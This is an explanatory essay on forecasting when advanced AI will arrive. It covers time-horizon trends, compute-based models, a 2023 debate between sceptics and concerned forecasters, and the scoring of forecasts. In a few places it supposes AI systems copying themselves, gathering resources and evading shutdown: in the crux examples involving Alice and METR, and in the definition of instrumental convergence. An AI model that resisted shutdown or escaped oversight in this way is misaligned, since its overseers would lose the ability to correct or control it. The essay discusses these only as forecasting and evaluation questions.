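People who agree on the series still have to decide how much of it to use. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) estimated that the 50% horizon had doubled about every 210 days over the long run, every 185 days in 2024 and every 135 days in 2025. Over three years, these rates multiply the horizon by about 37, 61 and 277. Using a longer period reduces noise by including more data points, but makes the estimate slower to reflect a real change in pace.

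In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster at METR, had to choose between extrapolating the long-run trend in AI time horizons and a recent pace that seemed faster. The record 50% horizon was about five hours, and the long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours by the end of the year. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) explains that the evidence for a faster pace was ambiguous, so Cotra raised the forecast only to 24 hours. METR soon estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, and by early March Cotra considered the forecast much too conservative.

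The AI Futures Project, by contrast, gave more weight to recent models. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), Kokotajlo's estimate of the current doubling time fell from 5.5 months to 4, and Eli Lifland's fell to 4.5.

#### Problems with the scale

The doubling time appears more reliable than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks. No variation of the analysis changed the doubling time by as much as 10%, but a plausible systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A forecaster can tolerate an error of that size, since it shifts the date on which AI reaches a given horizon by only 1.2 doublings, or five to eight months.

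Multiplying task length by the same factor doesn't always raise the difficulty for AI by the same amount. Fithian (2026) found in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that tasks taking people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks taking two minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some of the trend's past speed may come from AI crossing this easy range. Difficulty rises more steadily outside it, which makes extrapolating from three hours to eight somewhat safer.

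*General capability* (Lewis, 2026) takes the objection further. To tell whether AI is improving exponentially or slowing down, a forecaster needs a scale on which every unit is the same amount of improvement, as every degree Celsius is the same amount of warming. No measure of AI capability has this property, so the shape of a graph may reflect the choice of scale more than the progress of AI. This weakens predictions of a slowdown and of an explosion equally. It weakens the narrow forecast of when AI will complete eight-hour software tasks less, because completing those tasks is the event being forecast.

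The objection matters most when someone uses software tasks to forecast AGI. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that the recent acceleration is concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers, so companies can train models by trial and error. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes attempts to measure other abilities. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

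To get a date from a trend, forecasters must also choose what level counts as reaching the milestone. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) admit in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that nobody knows what time horizon corresponds to an "automated coder", AI that a leading company would value more than all its human software engineers. It isn't even clear that any finite horizon would be enough. In early 2026, Kokotajlo reduced the required 80% horizon from three years to one after being impressed by Opus 4.6. If the horizon doubles every four months, this change alone brings the milestone forward by about six months. The group has since looked for other trends to extrapolate, including company revenue and how much AI speeds up software engineers.

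### Modelling the causes

A causal model estimates each of the factors that produce AI progress and calculates a date from them. Its main advantage over trend extrapolation is that it can predict a change of pace. If AI has improved because companies spend several times more on computing power each year, progress should slow when they run out of money, which extrapolating the trend would not predict. When a causal forecast fails, people can also find out which estimate was wrong and correct it, whereas they learn much less from a failed hunch.

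The most influential example is Cotra's draft report on "biological anchors", written in 2020 for the foundation Open Philanthropy. The report is now mainly of historical interest, but its method is still worth going through step by step.

1. Estimate how much computation the human brain does. A typical figure is about 10¹⁵ operations per second.
2. Use biology to estimate how much computation it would take to train transformative AI. A person reaches adulthood after about a billion seconds, which makes roughly 10²⁴ operations. All the animal brains in evolutionary history did something like 10⁴¹. Most of Cotra's probability went to estimates between these extremes, based on training a neural network that does about as much computation as a brain.
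3. Project how much computation a developer will be able to afford each year, given the falling price of hardware and rising budgets.
4. Estimate how quickly better algorithms will reduce the amount of computation needed.
5. Find the chance that the affordable amount exceeds the required amount by each year.

Cotra's median was around 2050. Yudkowsky objected in 2021 that the brain's computation reveals little about how much engineers will need, because they will use computation so differently. If he is right, the first two steps are worthless, and doing the others carefully cannot make the forecast reliable.

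The writer Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, reviewed Cotra's model in 2026 and concluded instead that most of its inputs had held up fairly well and that the main mistake was the estimate of algorithmic progress. Cotra assumed that every two to three years, better algorithms would halve the computation needed. Epoch AI later estimated that for language models the halving time was about eight months.

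A simplified calculation shows how much this parameter can matter. Suppose that, with today's algorithms, AGI would need a billion times as much computation as the largest training run so far. A billion is about 30 doublings. Better hardware and larger budgets together double the available computation every year.

- If algorithms halve the requirement every two and a half years, the gap closes by 1.4 doublings a year and disappears after 21 years.
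- If they halve it every eight months, the gap closes by 2.5 doublings a year and disappears after 12 years.

Some critics suspect that the problem was the forecaster's freedom to choose inputs, rather than a single bad number. When a model has many uncertain inputs, a forecaster can adjust them, perhaps without noticing, until the date seems reasonable. Cotra moved the median to 2040 in 2022 mostly because of further thought and conversation, not new events. Alexander replies that Cotra had little room to adjust the input for algorithmic progress, because only one study of it existed when the report was written. That study also greatly underestimated the rate of progress, and using its estimate without any rounding would still have produced a late date. This is a good defence of Cotra's honesty, but it also shows that a detailed model can be no better than its least certain input.

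### Slow diffusion or faster research?

Forecasters often disagree about timelines because they include different causes. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor start from how earlier general-purpose technologies spread. They distinguish between inventing AI methods, developing useful products and adopting those products, and each stage has its own limits on how fast it can go. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electric motors because owners first had to redesign buildings and working practices organised around steam power. Hospitals, courts and banks have good reasons to adopt AI even more slowly. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect AI to transform the economy over decades, even if its abilities improve quickly.

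They also doubt that test scores are good evidence of performance in real work, since tests tend to contain the parts of a job that are easiest to specify. A model can pass a law examination without being able to run a case. When METR's models did badly on open-ended tasks in November 2026, Kapoor was not surprised, according to Newsroom America. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* similarly criticises people who conclude from rising scores on software tasks that AI will soon replace a large share of office workers.

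*AI 2027* starts its argument with AI companies, where these speed limits may hardly apply. They don't have to persuade hospitals or rebuild factories before using AI in their own research. Their staff are enthusiastic, and much of the work is writing code. Better AI can therefore speed up the research that produces the next AI. In the scenario, this lets AI progress from fully automated coding to superintelligence in less than a year. Kokotajlo and colleagues based the scenario partly on trend extrapolation, but also on simulation exercises, expert comments and Kokotajlo's experience at OpenAI. They wrote it one period at a time, then discarded the draft and did it again.

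The effect of this feedback depends on whether AI speeds up research faster than research gets harder. Suppose AGI is four years of research away at the ordinary pace, and after each ordinary year's worth of progress, AI makes research twice as fast as before. The total time is then 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 years, or just under two years. But if ideas also become harder to find, so that each step needs twice as much work as the previous one, the two effects cancel and AGI again takes four years. People who expect an explosion think the speed-up will outpace the growing difficulty. Sceptics expect the opposite, often because experiments need computer chips, which would still be scarce if research were automated.

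The first direct evidence on the speed-up supports the explosive view, though it covers only part of the argument. METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with a plausible range from 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI caused around 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI alone was therefore making progress about 1.7 times as fast, which is five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. They had not expected this. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) had put measured progress at only 65% of the scenario's pace, later revised to about 75%. A single estimate of the current speed-up doesn't show how quickly research gets harder, which determines whether faster progress leads to still faster progress.

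Narayanan and Kapoor could accept METR's figure and still expect a slow transformation, because research can speed up inside a laboratory while adoption outside it stays slow. Kokotajlo and colleagues would answer that a sufficiently capable AI could also speed up adoption by designing the products, persuading the customers and building new firms instead of waiting for old ones to change. Their main disagreement is over whether electricity spread slowly because of the technology itself or because people had to learn to use it.

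### What counts as an "outside view"?

Psychologists call a forecast based on similar past cases an "outside view", and one based on the details of the case at hand an "inside view". The outside view has a good reputation because research on planning found that people who consider only their own project tend to finish late. Both sides in the debate about AI have described their own forecasts as outside views.

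In *Taboo "Outside View"* (2021), Kokotajlo complained that the phrase "outside view" had come to cover many unrelated methods. People use it for base rates, trend extrapolation, averaging several models, deferring to experts, correcting for a suspected bias, and distrusting anything that sounds strange. Evidence that one of these methods works doesn't automatically support the others. Someone who rejects short timelines because of "the outside view" may mean that Davidson's calculation gives 2.6%, or only that AGI sounds like science fiction. Kokotajlo recommends naming the method instead of using the phrase.

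The label "outside view" is especially unhelpful here because it covers methods that disagree. Base rates with a first-year probability of 1/300 make AGI within ten years very unlikely. Extending METR's trend for ten years makes it look very likely, at least for software. Both methods count as outside views because they ignore the inner workings of AI.

### Combining the starting points

Few forecasters rely on a single method. Davidson gave initial weights of 30% each to calendar years, researcher-years and computing power, reserved 10% for the possibility that AGI can't be built, and then adjusted the weights to reflect that no one has built AGI so far. Forecasters can use the same technique to combine base rates with trends and causal models, but they then disagree about the weights.

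Suppose Iris and Jonas both accept that base rates give AGI a 3% chance within ten years, that the trend gives 70%, and that a causal model with bottlenecks gives 30%. Iris trusts history and weights the methods 70%, 15% and 15%. Her forecast is 0.7 × 3 + 0.15 × 70 + 0.15 × 30, or about 17%. Jonas thinks the trend is the best evidence and uses weights of 10%, 60% and 30%, which gives about 51%. Further research into the trend might not bring their forecasts much closer, because they already agree on the facts and calculations but disagree about how far to trust trends when the event has no precedent.

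The philosopher Toby Ord argued in 2026 that forecasters should give a broad distribution of dates. The evidence isn't strong enough to pin down one date, and well-informed people who have studied it for years still disagree, so nobody should be confident that the others are wrong. Ord points out that even Kokotajlo's forecast was broad at the time. It gave transformative AI a 28% chance of arriving during the current US presidential term, 35% during the next one, 13% during the one after that, and 24% later still. Anyone who reduces this forecast to one year will plan for a single situation, although governments, companies and the public mood would be different in 2038 than in 2028.

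Some of Ord's readers accept the broad distribution but disagree with the plans that seem to follow from it. They think people should prepare mainly for early dates, because if AI arrives early, there will be less time to fix mistakes and fewer people already working on the problem.

A distribution can also be too broad. Ord warns that uncertainty doesn't entitle people to believe whatever date they like, and a forecaster who gives every decade the same chance ignores evidence, as does one who names a single year. How much the distribution should narrow depends on how informative the latest evidence is. After METR's report on Anthropic, Lifland and colleagues put most of their probability for a superhuman AI researcher on 2027. Someone who gives more weight to base rates or to slow adoption could read the same report and still spread most of their probability over the following decades.

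## Why does long debate change so few minds?

People who trust different kinds of evidence can explain their reasons to each other at length and still disagree. The 22 participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's project on AI risk did this for eight weeks in 2023, and the two sides hardly changed their views. The project was an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. Its main question was about catastrophe rather than dates, but the participants also forecast dates, and much of their disagreement turned out to be about how long things take.

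### Eight weeks of argument

Rosenberg and colleagues recruited eleven sceptics and eleven people concerned about AI. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts, all of whom had given AI-caused extinction by 2100 less than a 1% chance in a tournament the year before. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew AI well. The team began recruiting from recommendations by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project.

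The debate ran from April 1 to May 31, 2023. Participants argued on an online forum, and every two weeks each had a video call with someone from the other side, where each had to summarise the other's view. The sceptics also read the case for taking AI risk seriously and could question experts from DeepMind and elsewhere. Each participant spent between 25 and 100 hours on the debate, and the sceptics generally spent more time than the concerned group.

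Everyone forecast the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. Such a catastrophe meant human extinction, or a collapse that kept either the world's population below one million or its yearly output below $1 trillion for at least a million years. The table gives the median answers to this and three other questions.

| Question | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
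| Existential catastrophe by 2100, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI that exceeds human cognitive performance in over 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| World economic growth above 15% in any year before 2070 | 2% | 43% |
| Year AI displaces humans as the main force determining the future | 2450 | 2045 |

Even the small convergence in catastrophe forecasts had little to do with the debate. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them, but three of the six said they did so because of the political response to AI. OpenAI had just released GPT-4, and governments and the public were paying more attention to the risks. Among the sceptics, five raised their forecasts, four lowered them and one corrected a typing error.

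The choice of participants also made large changes in forecasts unlikely. The team picked people from opposite ends of the debate rather than undecided people, who might have changed their forecasts more. The sceptics had already kept their low forecasts through a tournament that rewarded persuasive arguments.

People in other fields are often this stubborn too. For *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* (2025), Isch, Tetlock and Clark questioned 29 scholars from 13 adversarial collaborations, mostly in psychology and economics. The scholars rarely abandoned their original theories, but they often came away with a more nuanced understanding of the problem. One said that people don't change their minds much but "just open them a little wider." These scholars had usually run new experiments together, so they had fresh data to respond to, which the AI debaters lacked.

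Rosenberg and colleagues considered four explanations for the disagreement. The groups might have misunderstood each other, expected different events by 2030, expected different events in the longer run, or held different views of the world that went beyond AI.

### Did the two sides understand each other?

The two sides seem to have understood most of each other's arguments, which is evidence against misunderstanding as the explanation. Misunderstanding would have been the most hopeful explanation, because clearer arguments could fix it. At the end of the project, participants listed the best arguments for each side. The concerned group's account of the sceptical case closely matched the sceptics' own: extinction would require many things to go wrong, killing everyone is hard, and the arguments for danger are mostly theoretical. The sceptics also described most of the concerned group's case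 well, including the speed of recent progress and the difficulty of making AI pursue the goals its developers intend.

However, a commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary noticed that the sceptics left out the first argument on the concerned group's list, that human survival also requires many things to go right. Some participants still felt misunderstood. Rosenberg and colleagues call their evidence against misunderstanding "moderate" in one place and "strong" in another. "Moderate" seems fairer, since someone can repeat an argument accurately without seeing why other people find it convincing.

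Ignorance of the arguments may matter more among AI experts who have never taken part in such a debate. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 of them, about two-thirds of them academics. Their beliefs fell into two clusters. Some experts saw AI as a controllable tool, and tended to think it would have no goals of its own and that people could always switch it off. Others expected advanced AI to become an agent that tries to preserve itself and gain control.

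Many respondents did not know basic AI safety vocabulary. Only 21% knew "instrumental convergence" well or fairly well, and 63% had never heard of it or knew only the name. The term refers to the idea that AIs with very different aims would tend to pursue the same intermediate goals, such as acquiring resources and avoiding shutdown. Experts who knew the term better were less likely to think that people overstate catastrophic risks. Field suggests that scepticism may therefore come more from unfamiliarity than from real disagreement.

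The evidence for this is weak. The correlation was −0.23, so familiarity accounted for about 5% of the variation in that belief, and people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it. Only about 10% of the experts who received the survey answered it. Field also gave each respondent one of four short readings, three of them warnings about advanced technology and one an ordinary news article about AI. None had a clear effect on respondents' beliefs. The readings took less than five minutes and only 87 people continued past them, so the survey could easily have missed a small effect.

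A longer event did change minds, mostly those of newcomers. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) polled a Harvard audience about the risk of human extinction or permanent disempowerment. They polled the audience before and after an event of about an hour, which included a talk, a conversation with counterarguments, and audience questions. Among the 89 people who answered both polls, the median estimate rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range. The table excludes one person who had heard nothing about the subject before.

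| Familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised estimate | No change | Lowered estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% |

The groups began with similar estimates, so a lower starting point does not explain why the newcomers moved more. But Soares co-wrote the study and also gave the talk, which was based on his book, and the audience had chosen to attend. Some people may have felt pressure to agree, and Kestin and Soares did not check whether the changes lasted.

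The newcomers' response fits the lack of movement in the 2023 debate. An argument gives people new evidence mainly the first time they hear it. Someone whose forecast already accounts for an argument has no reason to change that forecast when they hear the argument again, however long the debate lasts.

### What would change a forecaster's mind?

Events might change people's minds when arguments don't. A crux is a question whose answer would change a person's forecast or narrow the gap between two people's forecasts. The participants and the team proposed about 250 possible cruxes, mostly about events that could happen by 2030. For the most promising ones, participants estimated how likely the event was and what their forecast of catastrophe would be if it happened. The team then calculated what each participant's forecast should be if the event didn't happen.

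Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary forecaster, Alice, who gives AI-caused catastrophe a 20% chance. She thinks there is a 35% chance that, by 2030, AI will copy itself and avoid shutdown. If it does, her forecast of catastrophe will rise to 28%. If it does not, her forecast must fall to about 15.7%, because the two possible forecasts, weighted by their probabilities, have to average 20%:

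0.35 × 28% + 0.65 × 15.7% = 20%

If Alice expected the news to raise her forecast on average, she should raise it now.

The "value of information" is the amount of uncertainty that someone expects the answer to remove. A standard measure of uncertainty about an event with probability p is:

H(p) = −p log₁₀ p − (1 − p) log₁₀ (1 − p)

It is zero when someone is certain and highest at 50%. The calculation for Alice takes three steps.

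1. Her uncertainty now is H(20%) = 0.2173.
2. It will be H(28%) = 0.2575 if the event happens and H(15.7%) = 0.1887 if it does not. The weighted average is 0.35 × 0.2575 + 0.65 × 0.1887 = 0.2128.
3. The value of information is the difference, 0.0045, or about 2% of her present uncertainty.

A reliable oracle that told Alice whether the catastrophe would happen would remove all of her uncertainty. Two per cent of that maximum is similar to what the median concerned participant expected to learn from some of that group's highest-ranked cruxes. When each person could choose their own best question, the median rose to about 5% of the maximum for the concerned group and 10% for the sceptics.

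#### Why the best crux closes so little of the gap

The answer to a question can change both sides' forecasts without bringing them closer together. The best crux for narrowing the disagreement was whether METR or a similar organisation would conclude by the end of 2030 that AI models can copy themselves, acquire resources and evade shutdown. The table shows the forecasts of catastrophe for a typical pair of participants, called by the aliases Blake and Yael.

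| Situation | Blake, sceptic | Yael, concerned | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| METR finds these abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| METR does not find them | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

Blake gave the finding a 15% chance and Yael gave it 31.5%. The team's method combines these into 22.2%, so the expected gap is 0.222 × 30.3 + 0.778 × 19.2, or about 21.7 points, one point less than before. Rosenberg and colleagues' logarithmic measure gives a slightly larger reduction of 5.35%, or about 1.2 points.

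Evidence of dangerous AI would push Yael and Blake further apart, because Yael would become much more worried and Blake hardly would. They would move closer only if the evidence didn't appear and Yael became less worried. Other sceptics would react more strongly than Blake, and their median forecast would rise tenfold to 1%. But the median sceptic thought there was only a 1% chance that METR would report such evidence.

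Very low forecasts also limit how much forecasters can expect to change their minds. Someone who gives catastrophe a 0.1% chance cannot consistently think it more than 10% likely that they will soon give it 1% or more, because a 10% chance of holding a 1% forecast already accounts for the whole 0.1%. And whatever happens by 2030, the catastrophe could still occur in the following seventy years.

A much better crux is possible in principle. Suppose one person gives explosive economic growth by 2030 a 1% chance and another gives it 44%, but both think catastrophe is very likely if it happens and very unlikely if it doesn't. They would almost agree once 2030 came. The real participants disagreed about both how likely such growth was and what it would mean. Ten of the 22 thought growth above 15% in some year before 2070 would make catastrophe more likely, eight thought it would make catastrophe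 less likely, and four saw no effect. Some took explosive growth as a sign of dangerously powerful AI, and others as a sign that people had learned to control it.

The two groups also differed over which evidence would be most informative. For the concerned participants it was news about AI safety research, and for the sceptics it was new lethal technologies or AI that had misbehaved in the real world. In both groups, the median person's estimate of the risk would not change on learning whether US growth would average at least 4% a year until 2030, a common topic in debates about AI.

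The figure of 5% may be too low. It covers one crux at a time, and several surprises together could have a larger effect. People are also poor at predicting how they will react. In one question, participants imagined two incidents in which AI killed large and growing numbers of people. The concerned participants' median estimate of the risk of catastrophe was 37% after about ten minutes' thought, but 17% after about an hour on a similar version. Concerned participants also expected new AI policies to change their forecasts very little, yet several lowered their forecasts that spring because politicians had started to take AI seriously.

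### Similar events in different centuries

Most of the disagreement therefore concerns what happens after 2030. The groups gave almost the same chance of powerful AI by 2100, but their median dates for when AI would replace humans as the main force in events were 405 years apart. Three of the eleven sceptics answered "never".

The sceptics gave several reasons for expecting such a long delay. The last few per cent of tasks might need humans for a very long time, just as self-driving cars have needed them for the rarest situations on the road. Robots might lag far behind software, and AI might run out of useful data to learn from. Society might also decide not to use what it had built. The median sceptic gave a 20% chance that people would develop powerful AI by 2100 but not deploy it widely, compared with 4% for the median concerned participant. These arguments resemble those of Narayanan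 and Kapoor, who expect AI to spread slowly even if its abilities improve quickly.

The groups disagreed much less when the team asked about a wider range of harms over a thousand years, including extinction, the loss of half the population and a severe fall in human well-being.

| When one of these harms first occurs | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
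| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| Not by 3023 | 70% | 60% |

These are separate medians, so the columns do not add up to exactly 100%. The sceptics expected nearly as much harm as the concerned group but spread it over many centuries, which makes the argument about risk partly an argument about timelines. Nobody has shown any skill at forecasting a thousand years ahead, though, so the similar totals may not mean much. The gap before 2100 depends on how harm is defined. The concerned group's final forecast was more than 150 times the sceptics' for existential catastrophe, but less than five times as high for the wider range of harms.

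### Slow change and long arguments

The groups also started from different assumptions about how the world works. Sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group started from the fact that the arrival of humans, a more intelligent species, wiped out large mammals on most continents. According to 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024), the sceptics also saw society as more resilient, and the groups disagreed about how well humanity could coordinate to regulate AI.

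One concerned participant observed that the two sides did the same kind of calculation from opposite starting points. Sceptics listed what would have to go wrong for humanity to die out. If four things must go wrong and each has a 20% chance given the previous ones, the risk is 0.2⁴, or 0.16%. Concerned participants listed what would have to go right for humanity to survive. If four things must go right and each has a 93% chance, the chance of survival is 0.93⁴, or 75%, which leaves a 25% risk. The inputs are invented, but the resulting risks are close to the two groups' real forecasts. Each step can look reasonable, and most of the difference comes from which outcome people treat as normal and which they think needs a chain of special events.

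The concerned group put more trust in arguments with several steps than the sceptics did. This need not reflect temperament, since anyone who predicts a break with precedent has to argue at length. The sceptics might be the ones making the long argument on a subject where they expected sudden change.

Another commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary accepted this explanation but thought it did not help the concerned group. The commenter argued that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, even when they have to be long. If such an argument fails to persuade intelligent people with excellent forecasting records, the commenter took that as a strong sign that it is not good enough. The commenter added that academic philosophy is full of arguments with plausible premises that convince their authors and few others.

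This is a good reason to discount an argument, but how much to discount it is less clear. The superforecasters earned their records mostly on geopolitical questions that settled within a year or two, where assuming slow change works well. They may be excellent judges of ordinary events but too quick to dismiss rare ones. The concerned group's appeal to extinct mammals also relies on a reference class rather than a long chain of theory, so the two sides were using different parts of history.

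### Trusted peers, careers and wishes

People learn much of what they believe about AI from others they trust. For both sceptics and concerned participants, the most informative question about events before 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. Sceptics would learn most from seeing the typical superforecaster give AI-caused extinction at least a 5% chance. Concerned participants would learn most if at least three of five well-known AI safety researchers halved their estimates of the risk. In that case, the median concerned forecast would fall from 25% to 6%, while the median sceptic's would not change. On average, learning the answer to the question about safety researchers would leave the two sides further apart.

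This could be conformity, but Rosenberg and colleagues think it more likely that participants treated their peers' opinions as evidence. If a careful colleague has changed their mind by 2030, they have probably seen something important. By the same reasoning, a sceptic ignores safety researchers' changes of mind, because someone whose arguments seem weak today could easily be persuaded by another weak argument. Each group can then keep its view indefinitely, because every member is waiting for the others to change their minds.

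Selection makes the members of such groups more alike. A student who thinks advanced AI is impossible is less likely to spend a career trying to build it, and someone who thinks it harmless is unlikely to join a safety organisation. Kestin and Soares note that career selection could lead AI researchers to underestimate the dangers of their work. Safety researchers chose their field largely because they were already worried. In both cases the opinion may have come before the expertise, so agreement within either group is weaker evidence than it appears.

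Motivated reasoning, which means applying a lower standard of proof to conclusions one would like to be true, could affect anyone in the debate. Staff at AI companies may own shares that gain value when investors expect rapid progress. The commenter who distrusted long arguments suspected the concerned group of bias because its members would be among the most important people in history if they were right. The commenter also thought that superforecasters had little to lose by raising their estimates, but a forecaster known for resisting hype has a reputation to protect.

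Suggesting a motive for a forecast is much easier than showing that the motive affected it. If financial interest strongly affected forecasts, people in the AI industry should expect faster progress than economists do. On the LEAP panel, the two groups' forecasts were broadly similar, which suggests that the effect is small among ordinary staff, though it may be larger among executives who are raising money.

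Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala tested a more personal motive in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012). Some people hope that advanced AI will cure ageing, so they might want it to arrive before they die. If this hope shaped their forecasts, a 30-year-old who expects to live to 80 would tend to put AI a little under 50 years away, and a 60-year-old a little under 20. Armstrong and Sotala compared past predictions with the predictors' life expectancies and found no such pattern. However, more than a third of the predictions put AI 15 to 25 years away, which is soon enough to interest people but too far off for anyone to check for a long time.

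### Should disagreement make people less confident?

A theorem by the mathematician Robert Aumann seems to show that rational people cannot agree to disagree. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* states that if rational people start with identical priors, and their current probabilities are common knowledge, those probabilities must be the same. Common knowledge means that each person knows the other's probability, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on without end.

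Suppose Kira and Leo both give AGI by 2040 a 50% chance. Each then privately consults a different adviser who is right 80% of the time, and the advisers' errors are independent. Kira's adviser says yes, so she moves to 80%. Leo's says no, so he moves to 20%. When they share their forecasts, each can work out what the other's adviser said. The two pieces of advice cancel out, and both return to 50%. If both advisers had said yes, Kira and Leo would each have started the conversation at 80% and ended it at 94%, so the forecast they agree on need not lie between the two they bring to the conversation.

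If Leo's prior were 1% instead of 50% and both advisers said yes, Kira would still reach 94%, but Leo would reach only 14%. They would have the same evidence, neither would have miscalculated, and further discussion would not help. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* describes the assumption of identical priors as particularly problematic in practice. The sceptics and the concerned group had very different starting points, so Aumann's theorem does not show that either group was irrational.

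Different priors do not fully justify the disagreement. Kira can ask why her prior is 50% and Leo's is 1%. If the only reason is that she studied computer science and he studied history, she needs a reason to think her education was the better guide to AGI.

Philosophers have a related dispute about "epistemic peers", people who are equally well informed and equally good at reasoning about a question. According to the equal-weight view, someone who disagrees with a peer should give the peer's opinion as much weight as their own. In David Christensen's standard example, two friends divide a restaurant bill in their heads, and one gets $43 per person while the other gets $45. If they are usually equally reliable, neither should remain confident in their own answer.

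Thomas Kelly and other defenders of a more steadfast view reply that the original evidence still matters. If one friend added up the bill correctly and the other made a mistake, the evidence supports the correct answer, and averaging the two would give weight to the error. But a person who has made a mistake usually feels just as sure as one who has not. The equal-weight view protects people from errors they haven't noticed, but it can also lead them to abandon good reasoning whenever someone objects, which the steadfast view prevents.

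Giving both sides of the AI debate equal weight is not straightforward, because the result depends on the method. The simple average of the two groups' final forecasts, 0.12% and 20%, is about 10%, but averaging them on a logarithmic scale of odds gives 1.7%. For dates, the midpoint between 2045 and 2450 is around 2247, which represents neither side's view. A better method is to average the probabilities for each year. Someone who gives equal weight to a forecaster with a median of 2045 and one with a median of 2450 should then see at least a 25% chance that the event happens by 2045 and at least a 25% chance that it happens after 2450 or never.

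Adam Elga, who defends the equal-weight view, argues that the view has less force in disputes that involve many connected questions. The friends in the restaurant disagree about one sum, whereas the sceptics and the concerned group disagreed about theory, history, human institutions and whose opinion to trust, so neither side had much reason to regard the other as a peer on this subject. But people who treat disagreement as proof that their critics reason badly can dismiss every critic. To avoid this, they need a way to judge reliability that does not depend on the dispute, such as each side's record on forecasts whose outcomes are already known.

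## How are accuracy and calibration measured?

Forecasters' records are harder to compare fairly when the forecasts are probabilities. Someone who gives each of several events a 70% chance expects about three in ten not to happen, so a single miss doesn't show that the forecaster was wrong. Scoring works only over many forecasts, and scoring methods differ in which qualities they reward.

### Calibration and the Brier score

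Calibration is how closely a forecaster's stated probabilities match how often the events happen. To measure it, a researcher takes all the events that a forecaster gave a 70% chance, calculates what share happened, and does the same for every other probability. A calibration curve plots these shares against the stated probabilities. A perfectly calibrated forecaster's points lie on the diagonal. An overconfident forecaster's curve is flatter, because events given a 95% chance happen less often than that and events given a 5% chance happen more often.

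The meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed the most common measure of accuracy, the average squared gap known as the Brier score, in 1950:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p − o)²

Here N is the number of forecasts, p is the forecast probability, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who is always certain and always wrong scores 1.

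Suppose Mona forecasts ten events. She gives five of them an 80% chance, and four of those happen. She gives the other five a 20% chance, and one of those happens. Eight of her forecasts are 0.2 away from the outcome, and two are 0.8 away. The squares of these distances are 0.04 and 0.64, so her average squared distance is (8 × 0.04 + 2 × 0.64) / 10, or 0.16.

The Brier score splits into three parts:

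Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

- Reliability is the average squared gap between each stated probability and how often the events given that probability happened. Despite the name, lower is better, and zero means perfect calibration.
- Resolution is the average squared gap between those frequencies and the overall frequency. It is high when a forecaster separates the events that will happen from those that won't.
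- Uncertainty is b × (1 − b), where b is the overall frequency. It depends only on the questions.

The table compares Mona with two others who forecast the same ten events. Nils sorts the events into the same two groups as Mona but gives each event a 95% or 5% chance, while Olga gives every event a 50% chance.

| Forecaster | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
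| Mona (80% and 20%) | 0 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| Nils (95% and 5%) | 0.0225 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.1825 |
| Olga (always 50%) | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Olga is as well calibrated as Mona, since half of the ten events happened, but her forecasts don't help anyone decide which events to prepare for. Nils is overconfident but still scores much better than she does. Decker (2026) makes the same point with an example from sport in *Do Prediction Markets Create Information?*. In a league without draws, half of all results are wins, so a market that gives every team a 50% chance of winning is perfectly calibrated but provides no information about who will win. A market that gives one team in each game a 100% chance and is wrong 1% of the time is less well calibrated but far more useful. Its Brier score would be 0.01.

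Brier scores on different sets of questions are not comparable because of the uncertainty term. If only 1% of the events in a set happen, someone who gives each of them 1% will score about 0.01. That looks much better than Mona's 0.16 but takes no skill beyond knowing the base rate. Forecasters can be compared fairly only if they answered the same questions, preferably at the same time.

### Rules that reward honest forecasts

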